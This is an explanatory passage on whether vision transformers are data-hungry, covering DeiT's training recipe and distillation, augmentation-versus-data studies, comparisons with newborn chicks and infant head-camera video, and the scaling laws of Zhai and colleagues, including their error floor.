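DeiT-B has 86 million parameters and was trained for 300 epochs, the same as ViT-B/16 in the 2020 ImageNet run. Training took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. DeiT-B reached 81.8% top-1 accuracy at a resolution of 224 pixels, and 83.1% after another 20 hours of fine-tuning at 384 pixels, compared with 77.9% for ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels. The architecture, images and number of epochs were the same, so the five-point gain came from the training recipe.

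Much of that recipe is data augmentation, altering the training images at random so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. RandAugment applies a few random operations to an image, such as rotating it or changing its contrast. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% beagle and 30% teapot gets a label in those proportions. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Repeated augmentation uses three differently altered copies of each image within an epoch. Each epoch then covers only a third of the dataset, so the total number of images processed stays the same.

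The researchers also used stochastic depth, a form of regularisation that skips randomly chosen layers during training. They then changed one part of the training procedure at a time and measured ImageNet accuracy.

| Change to the recipe | 224 pixels | 384 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| No RandAugment | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| No repeated augmentation | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| No Mixup or CutMix | 75.8 | 76.7 |
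| SGD instead of AdamW as the optimiser | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| No random erasing | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| No stochastic depth | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Without Mixup and CutMix, the model did worse than ViT-B/16 had in 2020. The last two runs failed to train, and the researchers suspected that the remaining settings no longer suited them. They did not retune the recipe after each change, so some parts of the recipe probably matter less than the table suggests.

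Augmentation also helps convolutional networks, so DeiT-B's lead over older ones is weak evidence about architecture. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained several convolutional networks from the RegNetY family with a similar recipe, and these had a small advantage over the transformers at 1.3 million images. The largest, with 84 million parameters, scored 82.9% at 224 pixels, 1.1 points above DeiT-B, though it took about 20% longer to train. A smaller one with 21 million parameters scored 80.0%, against 79.8% for a transformer of nearly the same size.

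The transformer also learned from a much smaller dataset. Trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, DeiT-B scored 97.5% and the large RegNetY 98.0%. The researchers trained for up to 7,200 epochs so that the network would process about as many images as in an ImageNet run. Pretraining on ImageNet raised DeiT-B's score to 99.1%.

### Labels from a convolutional teacher

Touvron and colleagues got their best results with distillation, in which a network is trained on the outputs of another network, the teacher, as well as on human labels. This can help partly because augmentation sometimes makes the human label wrong. For example, if a photograph labelled "cat" has a small cat in one corner, a random crop may leave the cat out. The teacher's label is based on the crop itself, so it can match what the crop shows.

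For this purpose the researchers added one more vector to the transformer's input, the distillation token. Like the class token, it passes through every layer and exchanges information with the patches. During training, the class token's output $p_{class}$ has to match the human label $y$, and the distillation token's output $p_{distil}$ has to match the teacher's top answer $y_t$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_{class}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_{distil}, y_t),$$

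where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. At test time, the model adds the two sets of probabilities and picks the highest.

Standard distillation, which trains the student to match all of the teacher's output probabilities, did not improve on the 81.8% baseline. Training the student to match only the teacher's top answer raised accuracy to 83.0%, and adding the distillation token raised it to 83.4%. As a control, the researchers gave the model a second class token trained on the same human label as the first. The two tokens became almost identical and accuracy did not improve, so the benefit came from the teacher's labels, not from the extra token.

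After training for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuning at 384 pixels, the distilled model reached 85.2%, compared with 84.15% at the same resolution for ViT-B/16 pretrained on JFT-300M. The teacher had trained only on ImageNet, so distillation added no new images. But the two runs differ far less in the number of images processed than in dataset size, since 1,000 epochs of ImageNet are about 1.3 billion image presentations and the JFT run used about 2.1 billion. Distillation also requires compute to train and run the teacher.

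Oddly, a convolutional network was a better teacher than a more accurate transformer. When the teacher was DeiT-B itself, a transformer with 81.8% accuracy, the student reached 83.1% at 384 pixels, the same as without a teacher. When the teacher was a RegNetY, a convolutional network with only 80.0% accuracy, the student reached 83.6%. The best RegNetY teacher raised that to 84.2%.

Touvron and colleagues thought that the transformer probably inherited some of convolution's inductive bias through the teacher's labels. The transformer disagreed with the convolutional network on 13.3% of test images before distillation and 10.2% after it. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, and they acknowledged that the question is hard to settle. The distilled model disagreed with the undistilled transformer on 10.7% of images, so it was about midway between the two. A teacher with the student's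 own architecture and training recipe may also make many of the same mistakes as the student, in which case its labels would add little whatever biases it had. Testing a transformer teacher trained in some other way would have helped to separate these explanations, but DeiT-B was the only transformer teacher they tried.

The 85.2% is therefore a poor test of whether a transformer can do without convolution's assumptions. The undistilled 83.1% is a better one.

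### How much data a recipe is worth

Six months later, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), a Google group that included several of the original vision transformer researchers, measured how far a better training recipe can make up for having less data. In *How to train your ViT?*, they trained transformers of several sizes under 28 settings, which combined two levels of regularisation (none, or dropout with stochastic depth), seven strengths of augmentation and two values of weight decay. They trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs and on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, for 30 and for 300 epochs. The 300-epoch ImageNet runs therefore used about the same compute as the 30-epoch ImageNet-21k runs.

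"How to train your ViT?" (Steiner et al., 2021) found that well-chosen augmentation and regularisation improved accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in data. With these techniques, the best models trained on ImageNet did about as well as the same models trained without them on the larger ImageNet-21k. Reaching that accuracy still took about as much compute as training on the larger dataset.

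The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) at 384 pixels for the best setting they selected in each case. The JFT figures come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

| Model | ImageNet, 300 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs | JFT-300M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 (22 million parameters) | 80.70 | 80.22 | 83.15 | – |
| ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 81.63 | 83.46 | 86.15 | 84.15 |
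| ViT-L/16 (307 million) | 77.21 | 84.48 | 87.08 | 87.12 |

The small model gained nothing from ten times as many images at equal compute, the middle one gained 1.8 points, and the large one gained more than seven. None of the 28 settings made ViT-L/16 work well on ImageNet alone. It improved by only 0.7 points over its 2020 score and stayed behind the much smaller ViT-S/16. So the tenfold figure is a rough generalization from a particular set of models. DeiT-B's 83.1% also shows that augmentation can do more for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet than these settings achieved.

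ViT-L/16 matched its JFT result after 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k, a public dataset about one twenty-fifth the size of JFT. Counting repeats, it processed about four billion images in 300 passes over some 13 million, close to the 4.2 billion in the JFT run. ViT-B/16 scored two points higher with ImageNet-21k than with JFT, but it also processed nearly twice as many images in the ImageNet-21k run. For these models, the total number of images processed predicts ImageNet accuracy better than the number of distinct images does.

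Some of the differences are small enough for the choice of model to matter. Steiner and colleagues first chose among their ImageNet-21k models using images held out from ImageNet's training set. But ImageNet-21k contains those images, and the large models had memorised them. Choosing with a separately collected test set instead raised ViT-L/16's accuracy from 85.59% to 87.08%, with no further pretraining.

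Augmentation can also make results worse. On ImageNet, almost every setting improved on plain training. On ImageNet-21k with 30 epochs, every kind of augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 epochs, augmentation helped more models, but still not the smallest. This is probably because a small model trained for 30 epochs on 13 million images is not yet overfitting, so distorting the images only makes the task harder.

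Pretraining on more real images still gave better results on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers fine-tuned their models on VTAB, a collection of 19 tasks that includes satellite images, medical images and judgements of distance. At equal compute, the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better than the one pretrained on ImageNet in all three of VTAB's categories, although their ImageNet results had been much closer. ImageNet accuracy overstates how well a model pretrained on ImageNet will do on other tasks, and augmenting the photographs doesn't add kinds of objects and scenes that the dataset lacks.

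There was also a lower limit on dataset size. On a pet dataset of about 3,000 images, no amount of training from scratch came near the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. On about 30,000 satellite images, training from scratch came close only after an extensive search and a hundred times the compute. The study measured how much a recipe helps a transformer, but it included no purely convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how much the same search would have helped a ResNet.

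### Augmentation as an assumption about images

Augmentation tells a network something about images that the labels alone do not. Let $t$ be a random alteration, such as a crop or a mirror reflection, and $f$ the network. Ordinary training lowers the loss of $f(x)$ against the label $y$. Training with augmentation lowers the average of

$$\mathrm{loss}(f(t(x)),\, y)$$

over many choices of $t$, and so pushes the network to give $t(x)$ the same answer as $x$. Whoever chooses the alterations is asserting that they leave the category unchanged. Mixup and CutMix make a different assertion, that a mixture of two pictures deserves the same mixture of labels.

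Altering a training image leaves its label correct for some tasks but not others. Mirroring a photograph of a beagle doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". Changing the colours matters little for recognising a chair but a lot for telling ripe fruit from unripe. Enlarging a crop changes the right answer when the task is to estimate how far away a car is, as in one of the VTAB datasets.

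Translation equivariance is a similar kind of knowledge, which convolution builds into the architecture. A transformer trained on random crops has to learn from examples that position rarely matters. This takes computation, but the transformer can also learn exceptions. Augmentation can even make early attention heads local, as CutMix did in the experiment by Santiago Toledo and Martínez. DeiT removed convolution from the network and put some of the same knowledge about photographs into the training recipe. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that nearly all of the techniques came from years of work on convolutional networks.

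### Transformers and newborn chicks

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, NeurIPS 2023) tests whether vision transformers need a lot of data by comparing them with newborn chicks, using Justin Wood's 2013 experiment. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, which rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. After a week, they had imprinted on it. In the second week, one screen showed this object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar object. A chick succeeded on a trial if it spent more time with the imprinted object. The task is hard because changing the viewpoint can alter the image more than changing the object does. The chicks performed well across all 12 viewpoint ranges.

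Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick through it. They recorded 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each of the four rearing conditions, at ten images a second, or a little over two hours of simulated experience. On these they trained small vision transformers without labels. The training objective uses time as the teacher. If $z_t$ is the network's output for the image at step $t$, the loss is

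$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau)+\exp(s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq t}\exp(s(z_t,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss is low when an image's output resembles those of the next two images and differs from those of the others in the batch. The network thus learns to treat views within about 300 milliseconds of each other as views of the same thing. This too is an assumption about the world, and it does the work that augmentation did in DeiT.

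To test the trained networks, the researchers froze them and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two objects apart. When they trained the classifier on 11 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth, all the transformers did at least as well as the chicks. When they trained it on one range and tested it on the other 11, the transformers did about as well as the chicks. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of images increased from 1,250 to 10,000 to 80,000, and larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones.

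The linear classifier had an advantage because it trained on thousands of labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object, and counted the model as correct when it reconstructed that object better than the new one. The model was correct in 62.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is clear evidence of some recognition from new viewpoints, but the researchers did not compare the score with the chicks' performance.

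The researchers also chose how the virtual chick behaved. It kept the object in the centre of its view while walking, then turned its head at random for 9.5 seconds before walking on. These movements made the images vary, so the simulated data resemble what a real chick saw only to the extent that the virtual chick moved like a real one.

The study also compared architectures, and the older finding held up. A ten-layer convolutional network trained on the same images with the same time-based objective outperformed the transformer by 7.3%. It outperformed a second kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the video, by 19.6%. Pandey and colleagues suggested that convolution's inductive bias might explain the difference, but said that more experiments were needed to find the cause. A transformer can therefore learn the chicks' task from images of the chicks' surroundings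 but still make poorer use of those images than a convolutional network does.

### Learning from infants' head cameras

A chamber with one object is very different from ordinary life. For human infants, the closest equivalent is video from a head-mounted camera. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest collection of such video, recorded during the everyday activities of infants and young children. Networks trained on this kind of video have usually done much worse than networks trained on curated photographs, perhaps because the video is blurred and shows few different places.

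Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results by changing the training task. They gave a vision transformer one complete frame of a BabyView video and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and trained it to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly show what has moved.

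To find an object's outline, the researchers artificially shift one patch of the object and see which other parts of the predicted image move with it. Related procedures extract depth and motion, and none of them uses labelled examples. After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the network identified the farther of two points with more than 90% accuracy. At outlining objects, it rivalled several networks trained on labelled data, though not the strongest. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

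The architecture alone does not explain this. The same transformer, trained on the same video, did substantially worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames. The standard version of V-JEPA2, another self-supervised method, came close to a perfect score on almost all categories of a test of simple physical events, but the version trained on BabyView did not. Whether 868 hours was enough therefore depended on what the network had to predict. Aw and colleagues describe their method as built-in structure that makes up for limited data.

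They did not test whether the network learns categories such as "cup" or "dog". Although infants' video can be enough for learning depth and motion, other work suggests that learning categories from it is much harder. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used a larger release of BabyView, with 2,441 hours of English-language recordings, to train models that match words to objects. The best model picked the right answer out of four 81.6% of the time, but its vision transformer had already trained on other images. Models whose vision transformers trained only on BabyView beat the 25% expected from guessing but remained far behind at every amount of data.

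### Why counting images is a poor comparison

ImageNet has 1.3 million separate images, but a child's visual experience isn't divided that way, so any count depends on what is treated as an image. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated that a five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has moved its gaze to a new point about 254 million times. If every fixation counts as an image, the child has seen 254 million. If only one in 60 counts, because the scene often hardly changes, the child has seen 4.2 million. A chick's count also depends on such an assumption. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a visual system learns from its input ten times a second, which gives a newborn chick 430,000 images in its first day if it sleeps half the time.

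The number of images a network has seen also depends on whether repeats are counted. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures and compared them with five convolutional networks. A large ResNet trained on ImageNet-21k was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. It trained on 14 million distinct images, which is close to the child's total if we count one new image for the child about every eight seconds. But the network went through them 30 times, and the resulting 420 million presentations are several times the child's total even if we count a new image every second. In most of their comparisons, the children needed less data, often much less. The networks were convolutional, so the gap between children and machines is not unique to transformers.

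Training sets with the same number of images can also differ greatly in content. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, examined head-camera images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. For categories such as cups and chairs, a single object made up 48% of an infant's views of the category on average, and the top three made up 78%. The infants saw few cups, but saw them from many angles and in many settings. The researchers then built small training sets of equal size, some dominated by varied views of a few objects and others spread evenly across objects. Two ResNets and a small vision transformer all recognised new objects from the same categories slightly better after training on the uneven sets. The order of the images may matter as well. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained models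 on video that began blurred and grey and gradually became sharp and coloured, as an infant's vision does, and found that this made recognition more robust.

It is also unclear when to start counting the images an animal has seen. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina and help to organise the visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small vision transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shapes, as in newborn animals. A newly hatched chick has therefore already had some visual training, in a brain shaped by evolution, whereas the transformer in the chick experiment started from random weights. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports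 Bowers's objection that such differences undermine any conclusion about cognition from these models. That seems too strong for the narrower question of what a network can learn from a given stream of images, which the experiments do answer, but it is a good reason not to quote a ratio between the number of images a child sees and the number a network is trained on.

### What "data-hungry" can mean

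These experiments can test whether a method is data-hungry in the sense of needing more distinct images than an alternative to reach the same accuracy with a stated recipe, compute budget and test. Vision transformers are mildly data-hungry compared with convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe. The accuracy gap was 1.1 points for the larger pair of models and 0.2 for the smaller pair.

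None of these studies trained both architectures with the same modern recipe on a series of dataset sizes, so converting 1.1 points into a number of images takes some guesswork. Steiner and colleagues found that ten times the data at equal compute added 1.7 points to ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of dataset size over that range, 1.1 points correspond to roughly four times as many images. This is a crude estimate from one model and two datasets, but it is far below the often-cited 230-fold step between ImageNet and JFT-300M. The 2020 crossover point came from runs with no added regularisation, so it does not apply to DeiT's recipe.

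How well altered copies of images substitute for more images depends on the compute budget and the test. A laboratory with few images and plenty of compute can make many passes over altered copies, but one with plenty of images and little compute does better with fresh, unaltered images, at least for small and medium-sized models. A recipe that closes the gap on ImageNet leaves a larger gap on unfamiliar tasks.

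Model size matters most for predicting future data needs. At equal compute, adding real images did not improve a transformer with 22 million parameters but improved one with 307 million by more than seven points. Better training recipes had made 1.3 million images enough for models of DeiT's size, but the larger models that laboratories wanted to build next still needed more.

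## Scaling vision transformers to three billion images

Better recipes had improved results for models of fixed size trained on fixed sets of images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov et al., 2021), by four of the original vision transformer researchers, measured the effects of varying model size, dataset size and training length. They trained models with 5 million to 1.8 billion parameters on 30 million to 3 billion images from JFT-3B, and ran a smaller study on 1.3 to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k. Training a single model took anywhere from less than one TPUv3 core-day to more than 10,000.

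### One run, many training lengths

Most models trained for between 20,000 and 4 million steps of 4,096 images, or 82 million to 16 billion images counting repeats. The usual schedule shrinks the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero over a length fixed in advance, so each length needs its own run, which would have taken a great deal of compute. Zhai and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate slowly in one long run and branched off at several points to bring it quickly to zero. This produced finished models at many lengths, with slightly lower accuracy than separate runs would have given.

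They also penalised large weights much more heavily in the network's last layer than elsewhere. For ViT-B/32, this raised accuracy on ImageNet with five labelled images per category from about 57% to about 61%, although it made the model worse at its pretraining task. Switching from JFT-300M to the new JFT-3B dataset added about one point at the same training length, even before the model had seen 300 million images, so less repetition can't be the whole explanation. Differences between these models and those of 2020 therefore reflect a better training recipe and a somewhat better collection of images as well as scale.

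### Which resource runs short

The table shows each model's best 10-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, across all training lengths. The 10-shot test is a linear evaluation with ten labelled images per category.

| Model | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
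| ViT-B/32 | 87 million | 67.3 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 303 million | 72.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

The tiny model, Ti/16, is limited by its size, so training it on a hundred times as many images made essentially no difference. Zhai and colleagues put B/32 in the same group, but in their results it gained about three points between 30 and 300 million images and almost nothing after that.

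Thirty million images were too few for L/16, whose error stalled between 27% and 28% on that set but reached about 19% on the larger ones. Overfitting on the small set damaged the model's frozen features. Their accuracy peaked after about 55 passes over the images and had dropped to 67.2% after about 550. Fine-tuning on ImageNet repaired the damage, and those two versions of the model scored 85.5% and 85.6%.

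When training is short, compute is the bottleneck and the size of the dataset hardly matters. After 20,000 steps, L/16 scored between 49.6% and 50.6% whichever of the four datasets it was trained on. It had processed only 82 million images by then, fewer than three passes over the smallest dataset.

Zhai and colleagues concluded that the largest models still benefit when the dataset grows from one to three billion images. Their tables list the two largest models, g/14 and G/14, only with three billion, so the evidence from training the same model on both datasets comes from L/16. It gained half a point in the 10-shot test, half a point after fine-tuning, and 0.9 points on ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. The improvement is probably real, but half a point is a small gain from two billion extra images. The paper's graph of accuracy against dataset size shows the best model for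 each dataset, so it may mix the benefit of more data with that of a larger model.

### Larger models learn more from each image

Larger models need to see fewer images to reach a given accuracy. In the 10-shot test, Zhai and colleagues found that the smaller Ti/16 had to see nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same accuracy. L/16 reached 49.7% after seeing 82 million images, while Ti/16 needed 4.9 billion, about 60 times as many, to reach 50.1%. The ratio grows at higher accuracies because Ti/16 is already close to its limit of 52%. With fine-tuning, Ti/16 needed about 20 times as many images as L/16.

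This changes what it means to say that large models need more data. Even on 30 million images, L/16 at its best did slightly better than every smaller model in the table. It needed the larger datasets to make full use of its size, and to justify its cost. (On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, large transformers really had done worse than small ones, so the pattern has a lower limit.)

When the target accuracy is low, a larger model can need fewer images than a small one but more compute. L/16 performs about 49 times as many operations per image as Ti/16. After fine-tuning, L/16 scored 75.5% having seen 82 million images in pretraining, and Ti/16 scored 75.0% having seen 1.6 billion. Ti/16 saw 20 times as many images but used less than half the compute. With larger compute budgets, larger models do better because small ones stop improving. Zhai and colleagues concluded that it is wasteful to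 add compute without also enlarging the model.

### The double-saturating power law

For each amount of compute, one of the trained models has the lowest error. Together these models form a frontier, which Zhai and colleagues described with the formula

$$E = a(C + d)^{-b} + c.$$

$E$ is the error rate as a fraction and $C$ is the pretraining compute in TPUv3 core-days. The paper's graphs give these constants for ImageNet error:

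| Pretraining data and test | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JFT-3B, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| JFT-3B, 10-shot | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-21k, 10-shot | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.57 |

The constant $c$ is the error floor, which would remain even with unlimited compute, and any error above it is reducible. When $d$ is small, $a$ is roughly the reducible error after one core-day of training, so the fine-tuning law gives 26 points of reducible error on top of a floor of 9.

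The exponent $b$ sets how fast the reducible error shrinks as compute grows. In the fine-tuning law, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by $10^{-0.35}$, or about 0.45. The predicted total errors at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 core-days are 34.9%, 20.6%, 14.2%, 11.3% and 10.0%. The first tenfold increase removes 14 percentage points and the last only about one, even though each removes the same share of the reducible error.

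The shift $d$ keeps the power term from growing without limit as compute approaches zero, since a classifier's error can't exceed 100%. At half a core-day, the 10-shot law predicts 75% error, and without $d$ it would predict 91%. At 100 core-days the shift makes no visible difference. The fine-tuning law still gives an error of about 139% at zero compute, so $d$ is best treated as a correction for the smallest models in the study.

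The curve flattens at both ends, so Zhai and colleagues called it a double-saturating power law. This shape is common. Villalobos (2023) described a typical learning curve in *Scaling laws literature review* as a flat stretch near random guessing, then a power law, then a plateau, and noted that a plain power law fits only the middle. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted curves to models trained on captioned images, and there too a formula with an error floor predicted the error of larger, held-out runs better than one without. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) also judged formulas by how well they extrapolate, which is a harder test than fitting points already measured.

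### What happens if the floor is left out

An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on $c$. Suppose a model has an error of 30%, made up of a 10% floor and 20 points of reducible error, and the exponent is 0.35. After a tenfold increase in compute, the error is

$$10 + 20 \times 10^{-0.35} = 18.9\%.$$

After a thousandfold increase it is $10 + 20 \times 1000^{-0.35} = 11.8\%$.

Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first two results and fits a pure power law to them. The error fell from 30% to 18.9%, so it was multiplied by 0.63. Under a pure power law, this happens with every tenfold increase in compute, so the forecaster would predict an error of $30 \times 0.63^3$, or about 7.5%, after a thousandfold increase. That is below the floor, so no amount of compute would reach it. The forecaster would also expect the error to reach 10% at about 240 times the original compute,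 but it never falls that low.

The pure power law also gives the wrong exponent, about 0.20 instead of 0.35, because it has no separate term for the fixed part of the error, which then looks like slow progress. As a result, it underestimates improvement at first and overestimates it later. Two data points aren't enough to detect the mistake, because a pure power law fits any two points exactly.

Including a floor helps only if it is estimated well, and the estimate comes mostly from the few largest runs. Zhai and colleagues saw those models start to fall behind a straight power law. A real limit would cause that, but so would training them too briefly or with poor settings. The formula also fit few-shot results on a dataset of pet breeds imperfectly, and the researchers wrote that perhaps the models were not ideal or "the law is not universal".

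### Does the floor belong to the model or the test?

Part of ImageNet's error floor comes from its labels. Each image has a single label, although a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories. Other labels are wrong. If 5% of test labels were wrong in ways that nobody could predict, a perfect classifier would score 95%. A model can exceed such a limit only by learning patterns in how people and procedures assigned the labels.

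The corrected ReaL labels, which accept several answers for an image where appropriate, suggest that the best models were partly learning the quirks of the original labels. After fine-tuning, ViT-G/14, the largest model in the study, scored 90.45% on the original labels, compared with 88.55% for the earlier ViT-H/14, a difference of about 950 correct answers out of 50,000. On ReaL, the scores were nearly the same, at 90.81% and 90.72%. Most of the improvement on the original labels therefore had no matching gain on the corrected ones.

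| Model | ImageNet | ReaL | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-L | 87.54 | 90.54 | 58.7 |
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | – | 68.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.55 | 90.72 | – |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 90.81 | 70.53 |

ViT-G/14 beat the convolutional network BiT-L by almost 12 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, but by only 0.27 points on ReaL. A forecaster who looked only at ReaL would miss the large difference on harder photographs and conclude that progress had stopped. Zhai and colleagues took the small differences on ReaL as a sign that ImageNet classification was close to saturation, and the ObjectNet scores support that reading. But ViT-G/14 had a newer recipe and dataset as well as a larger network, so its lead on ObjectNet doesn't measure the effect of scale alone.

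Errors in the original labels can't explain the whole error floor, though, because models still got about 9% of images wrong when scored against the corrected labels. The corrected labels may also contain errors, or the models may share weaknesses, but these accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which.

The fitted constants are better evidence that the floor doesn't depend only on the test. All three laws concern ImageNet's categories, but their floors differ. With JFT-3B pretraining, the floor is 12% in the 10-shot evaluation and 9% after fine-tuning. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead raises the 10-shot floor to 24%. Label errors in the test can't explain either difference, because the test was the same.

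Earlier work suggests that the floor should depend on the pretraining data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that when a dataset stays fixed and the model grows, the error falls roughly as a power law and then levels off at a value set by the size of the dataset, so more images lower the floor. The 24% floor is probably largely a limit of this kind, though the figure may also be off because the study used only four model sizes, from Ti/16 to B/16.

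A floor is also an average over many test items, so it doesn't show whether particular ones are out of reach. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that about a third of the questions stayed wrong at every model size and level of image detail tested. The fitted floor for a whole task could be close to zero even when the models never answered some of its questions correctly. Conversely, a high floor on an old benchmark can hide continuing gains elsewhere, as ObjectNet shows.

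The value $c = 0.09$ describes one family of models with one kind of pretraining, on a test with flawed labels, so it should not be read as the smallest error a vision transformer can achieve in general. Zhai and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold at larger scales or for other architectures, and they trained no convolutional networks for comparison.

### After ViT-G: larger encoders, then smaller ones

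In 2023, Google researchers trained ViT-22B, which has 22 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as ViT-G/14. They also used scaling laws to choose the shape of a much smaller model, meaning its width, its depth and the size of the two-layer networks inside its layers. Until then, designers had mostly enlarged all three together. The researchers instead fitted a curve with a floor to each dimension and used the results to work out the best shape for a given compute budget.

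The resulting model, SoViT-400m ("So" stands for "shape-optimised"), has about 400 million parameters and reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. It beat g/14, which has a billion parameters, and came close to G/14, which has 1.8 billion, though it needs less than half as much compute to run as G/14. This is consistent with the earlier finding that larger models do better, because SoViT-400m differs from those models in shape as well as size. But it means that parameter count alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Small models can also catch up more easily on ImageNet because scores on it are close to saturation.

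The small design turned out to be the more influential. Most large vision models in 2026 are parts of systems that also handle text. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model works from these. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders in several families of open models:

| Family | Language models | Image encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | all three sizes | 417 million parameters, frozen |
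| Molmo 2 | both sizes | shape-optimised, 400 million |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 and 4 billion | 300 million |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 to 235 billion | shape-optimised, 400 million |
| InternVL3.5 | up to 30 billion | 300 million |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 and 241 billion | 6 billion |

In Qwen3-VL, the language model grows from 8 to 235 billion parameters while the vision encoder stays the same size. InternVL3.5 is the exception, but even its largest encoder is much smaller than ViT-22B.

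*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tested whether a larger encoder would help. With a language model of 6.4 billion parameters, an encoder of 0.4 billion did about as well as one of 1.7 billion at every compute budget. The comparison held total compute equal, so the larger encoder was trained on less data. This is good evidence that enlarging the encoder is a poor use of a fixed compute budget at that scale, but much weaker evidence about what a large encoder could do with more compute. The language model may also handle some of the visual processing that a stand-alone classifier would have to do, which would reduce the need for a large encoder.

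### Satellite images and the limits of data

The JFT results came from ordinary photographs, which are plentiful. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Wickrema, Mace and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tried to find similar scaling laws for satellite images. They assembled about a million full images containing more than a quadrillion pixels. Cut into squares of 512 by 512 pixels, these images make about four billion pictures, comparable in number to JFT-3B.

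In the data experiment, the researchers trained a vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters on six nested subsets of the collection. The model had to reconstruct hidden parts of each image, and they measured its reconstruction loss on images held out from training. They reported that the loss fell as a power of the number of images, with an exponent of 0.03. If that exponent is accurate, ten times as many images would reduce the loss by only 7%, and halving it would take about ten billion times as many.

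The researchers fitted that exponent to three of their six runs. They excluded the other three as optimisation failures because they got stuck at a high loss early in training. The line explained 94% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.94$) with the three successful runs and 18% with all six. Leaving out failed runs is reasonable when the aim is to see what properly trained models can do, and Wickrema and colleagues said they planned to rerun them. But three points are very few for a scaling law. The range of dataset sizes is also unclear, because the paper describes subsets of up to 100,000 images in one place and up to a million in another.

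The fit also has the same problem as the invented example. The formula in the paper includes a floor, but the researchers estimated the exponent by drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes, which assumes that the floor is zero. If the true floor is high, the reducible part of the loss could be falling much faster than it would with an exponent of 0.03. Three points are too few to tell whether the floor is zero or high, so the formula is not yet a sound basis for deciding how many satellite images to collect.

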